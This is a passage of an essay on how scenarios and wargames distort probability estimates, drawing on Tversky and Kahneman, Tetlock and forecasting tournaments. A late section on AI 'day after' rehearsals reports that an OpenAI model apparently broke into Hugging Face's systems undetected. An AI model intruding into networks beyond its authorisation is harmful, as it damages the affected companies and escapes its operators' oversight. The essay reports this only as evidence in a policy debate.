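Some of the difference may be reasonable, because a forecaster who had never considered an invasion of Poland might learn something from the question and raise the estimate. But new information can't explain the results from 103 doctors, who ranked lists of symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. When a list contained both an unusual symptom and the same symptom paired with a typical one, 91% of the rankings, on average, put the pair higher. The doctors hadn't misread the question either, since 60 of the 62 whom Tversky and Kahneman asked said they had not assumed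 a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to provoke errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary work. They accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome could happen, but they warn against using scenarios as the main way to judge how probable that outcome is.

People also tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine how it would come about, which is called the simulation heuristic. A motive can help them imagine it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students read about a man under police investigation. Some considered the possibility that he had killed an employee, and others that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The students ranked the version with the motive as more likely, though he could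 have killed the employee for many other reasons. In similar problems, a motive had this effect when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't obvious.

A careful scenario of slow failure includes many motives for people's decisions. For example, a memo in which a competent manager argues for a higher quota makes the scenario a fairer test of the proposed rule, but also makes it seem more probable than it is.

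### What happens when experts imagine more futures

Some consultants recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, since people who imagine several futures should be less sure of any one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book divides experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas. Foxes did better in ordinary forecasts.

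Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their first estimates added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then had them consider detailed combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. Their new estimates added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), adds that the experts had raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. A similar exercise about Japan's economy had the same problem.

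Scaling the estimates down until they total 100% doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose an official thinks a rule has a 30% chance of failing and a 70% chance of working. A workshop then describes six separate ways it could fail, and the official gives each one 15%. The failures now add up to 90%, which brings the total to 160%. Dividing everything by 1.6 gives failure a 56% chance, nearly twice the first estimate, without any new evidence. The estimate for failure rose because the workshop split failure into six stories and left success as a single item. When Tetlock's foxes adjusted their estimates to total 100%, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

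In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was stronger for specialists than for well-informed people from other fields. The effect was also stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew with the amount of detail. A typical test of slow failure has all three features, since specialists write a detailed account of change. However, LeCompte describes only limited evidence that such exercises reduce accuracy.

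The hedgehogs' greater resistance to the exercise doesn't show that they judged the scenarios well. Tetlock and Lebow found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. A manager who is certain that the approval rule works would also resist a scenario in which it fails.

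### Scenarios that reduced errors

The best evidence that scenarios can help comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In the first year, 1,593 people answered questions through surveys, and 85 of the questions counted towards their scores.

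Each forecast received a Brier score, the sum over all the possible outcomes of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

People with scenario training made slightly better forecasts than people with no training, and people with probability training did slightly better still. In the first week of a question, people working alone had an average score of 0.44 (lower is better) without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. But among teams in a question's last week, those with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained ones, at 0.24 against 0.22.

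The scenario course included warnings against the errors the Canadian exercise had produced, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Tetlock's earlier one. The course taught people to imagine more possibilities, but also not to predict too much change or give a full set of alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 1. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from imagining more possibilities and how much came from the warnings. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability course and dropped the scenario one.

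Scenarios may also help people remember what they used to think. Experts tend to recall their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. According to LeCompte, exercises in reconsidering what could have happened moved their memories partway back towards their actual forecasts. An agency could use such exercises after a failure, when officials who approved every step may sincerely believe they had doubts at the time.

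Projecting recent trends forward may predict slow failures better than a scenario does. Collins notes that simple rules that assume the recent past will continue were more accurate than Tetlock's experts. At the fictional benefits agency, anyone who projected the fall in review times could see where it led. A scenario is more useful for asking why nobody would make that projection, or act on it.

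### Do organisations decide better?

Most scenario planning aims at better decisions rather than accurate forecasts, so these experiments don't settle whether it is worthwhile. Research on that question is plentiful but weak. *Scenario Planning in Organization*, a scoping review, lists many earlier reviews, including a review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette (2023). *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely has a robust or standard way to show what the recommended features achieve.

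The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research evaluating scenario planning. It concluded that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, have little connection to the organisation's work, or ignore its circumstances. The history of SIGMA fits this conclusion, but a scenario that strongly influences a minister could still make the decision worse.

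A better study could get results without waiting for rules to fail. Researchers could take forty draft rules, randomly choose twenty for a scenario test, and give the drafters of the other twenty the same amount of time to revise them in their usual way. Reviewers who didn't know which rules had been tested would then look for flaws in all forty. This would measure whether scenarios improve the text of a rule, but not whether people follow it six years later.

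The evidence on tabletop exercises is no stronger. In *Crisis exercises*, Rouse and Parker found plenty of guidance but little good theory or evidence about what makes an exercise effective. Rouse works for a company that responds to oil spills and Parker is a consultant, so neither has an obvious reason to understate the value of exercises.

An evaluator can ask participants how confident they feel, check whether the organisation revised its plans, or measure how people perform later. Confidence is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because a useful exercise can lower it. A manager who discovers that the manual fallback can handle only a small fraction of claims should leave less confident. Revised plans are better evidence because they show that somebody acted, but staff may never read them. Later performance matters most, and measuring it requires a real emergency or an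 unannounced test.

Rouse and Parker cite a British government summary of lessons from 24 exercises and real incidents since 2005. Problems with communication and with knowing what was going on recurred for more than 13 years. According to the summary, organisations had repeatedly identified some lessons without learning them. This is discouraging, but the problems might have been worse without the exercises.

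Many exercises are also too easy. According to Rouse and Parker, organisers often choose a scenario that participants can already handle and that ends neatly within eight hours, so success is almost guaranteed. An agency that wants to reassure a minister could test an oversight rule this way, by giving players a cooperative vendor and a system with an obvious fault.

### Why slow failures are harder to learn from

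There are few real cases to compare a slow-failure exercise with, unlike a fire drill. The organiser must decide how fast the workload grows, when the experienced staff leave and whether a journalist asks an awkward question, and any of these choices can determine the ending. If a rule fails in eight runs out of ten, that rate depends on the organiser's assumptions and doesn't estimate the rule's chance of failing in a real office. The result would be harder to rig if the organiser drew growth rates at random from a range that supporters and critics had agreed on, but the range could still be wrong. Players who know they are being tested are also more suspicious than they would be at work, and how much more is unknown.

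Experts also have trouble learning to judge such risks from experience. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that poor probability judgements are common where experts lack background data or don't find out how their judgements turned out. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an official who predicts that an oversight rule will last ten years may retire before anyone knows whether it did.

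A rare study of very long forecasts shows how slow this feedback is. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined predictions about changes to national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons. Experts made the predictions in 1988 and 1997, but Tetlock and colleagues could not score all of them until 2022. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where experts had no advantage even in shorter forecasts. A border change is easy to recognise, but people could still disagree after 25 years about whether officials had kept real authority over a decision.

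When an amendment works, there is usually nothing to see, because the failure it prevents doesn't happen. Suppose amended rules have a 10% chance of failing within five years, while similar rules without the amendment have a 20% chance. Halving the risk would be a great success, but an agency with one amended rule could not detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 200 offices with the amendment and 200 without it for five years.

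This would be easier if researchers measured something that changes sooner, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. That share can fall within months, and each office can supply hundreds of observations. Researchers would still have to show that a lower share leads to the failure they care about.

### When people treat a scenario as evidence

Vivid scenarios can also mislead people who never took part in the exercise. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to an Axios report from October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. The companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or power and water. By Lawson's account, they expected it within six to twelve months and were "racing to educate members of Congress".

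Lawson objects that news organisations treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat. A company imagines a disaster, journalists report that serious people are worried, and readers take that as a reason to worry too, although no one has shown that the attack is likely. Lawson also suspects that the rehearsals are partly a sophisticated form of marketing, because a frightening story can persuade Congress to adopt policies that suit the company telling it.

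The argument draws on thirty years of similar stories about cybersecurity. In the 1990s RAND developed a "Day After" method, and one of its studies, published in 1996, described devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and on Iran's neighbours. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response. A long series of imagined disasters that didn't happen is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the next one's likelihood, although one wrong story proves little about the method, particularly if its writers meant it as preparation and not as a forecast.

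Governments also use exercises to send messages. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States ran a large wargame, concluded from it that the country could survive a nuclear war, and did not hide this conclusion from the Soviet Union. Fiott considers such signalling legitimate, but warns that leaders may settle for the message and never invest in the ability to respond.

The best reply to Lawson is that some evidence for the danger doesn't come from scenarios. In July 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sources it cited said that the attack took hours, whereas a human hacker would have needed weeks, and that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal was another real intrusion. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it stands to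 benefit, and a legislator may have few other places to learn what the newest systems can do. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), Representative Andrew Garbarino said that meetings with the industry help make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can break into real networks, but much weaker evidence that an attack will cut off a country's water, and they don't support predicting one within the next year. They do weaken Lawson's appeal to history, because most of the failed predictions came before AI agents could carry out such attacks by themselves. Garbarino's point is less reassuring than it sounds, because a committee that learns which questions to ask from the companies it oversees may never ask the ones those companies would rather avoid. Lawson accepts that planning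 for disasters is worthwhile and that some researchers are making wargames more rigorous. He is right about the main point of disagreement, which is what an outsider can conclude from a rehearsal having taken place.

The same caution applies to stories of slow failure. For example, a campaigner who cited the fictional benefits agency as if it were a real case would make the mistake Lawson describes.

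### Remedies and the evidence for them

Writing several scenarios keeps people from planning for only one future, but Tetlock's results suggest it can make their probability estimates worse. Organisers should therefore describe the futures in which the rule works in as much detail as those in which it fails. This advice follows from how the estimates went wrong, but none of the experiments above tested it directly.

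There is better evidence for estimating probabilities separately from the story. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, yet 65% of the students gave a larger second figure. When the researchers asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, only 25% made the error. When students first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55, 11% made it.

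A tester can borrow this format by asking people to imagine 100 agencies with the same rule and say in how many the review time would fall below five minutes by year four, and in how many of those the vendor would also have become too expensive to leave. People should answer before they read the scenario, so the story can't influence them, and should look for real agencies to compare with. Training also helps. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training against common errors improved forecast accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments. Both results show that people can avoid some estimation errors, but neither shows that they can estimate the chance of a slow failure well.

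Rouse and Parker, drawing mainly on experience, recommend evaluators from inside and outside the field. Tetlock's finding about specialists is a more specific reason to use outsiders. Specialists know which contracts and budgets are realistic, so they should help write the scenario, but their estimates of its likelihood also rise most when they imagine it. Someone with general knowledge who didn't help write the scenario may be a better judge of how likely it is.

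Participants should write down their findings before they discuss them. Mellers and colleagues note that when people judge separately, their errors tend to cancel out, whereas groups often overlook information that only one member has. But in their tournament, teams were more accurate than people who worked alone, and people who could see others' forecasts without discussing them were in between. Writing first and talking afterwards should keep most of the benefits of both separate judgment and discussion, although the tournament didn't compare that order with any other.

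The organiser should also record in advance what would count as a failure. Rouse and Parker advise evaluators to judge an exercise by standards set beforehand rather than by whatever stood out in the closing discussion. They also recommend making someone responsible for each lesson and requiring evidence that something has changed. Without a written standard, supporters of the benefits agency's rule could watch players approve cases in 70 seconds and decide afterwards that 70 seconds was enough.

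Tetlock and colleagues propose a stricter version for long-running disputes, in which opposing schools of thought agree on bets and keep a public score. For example, a supporter and a critic of the approval rule could each predict what share of planted errors reviewers will catch in one year and in two. They would get a first answer in a year instead of ten, but only about the signs they had agreed to watch.
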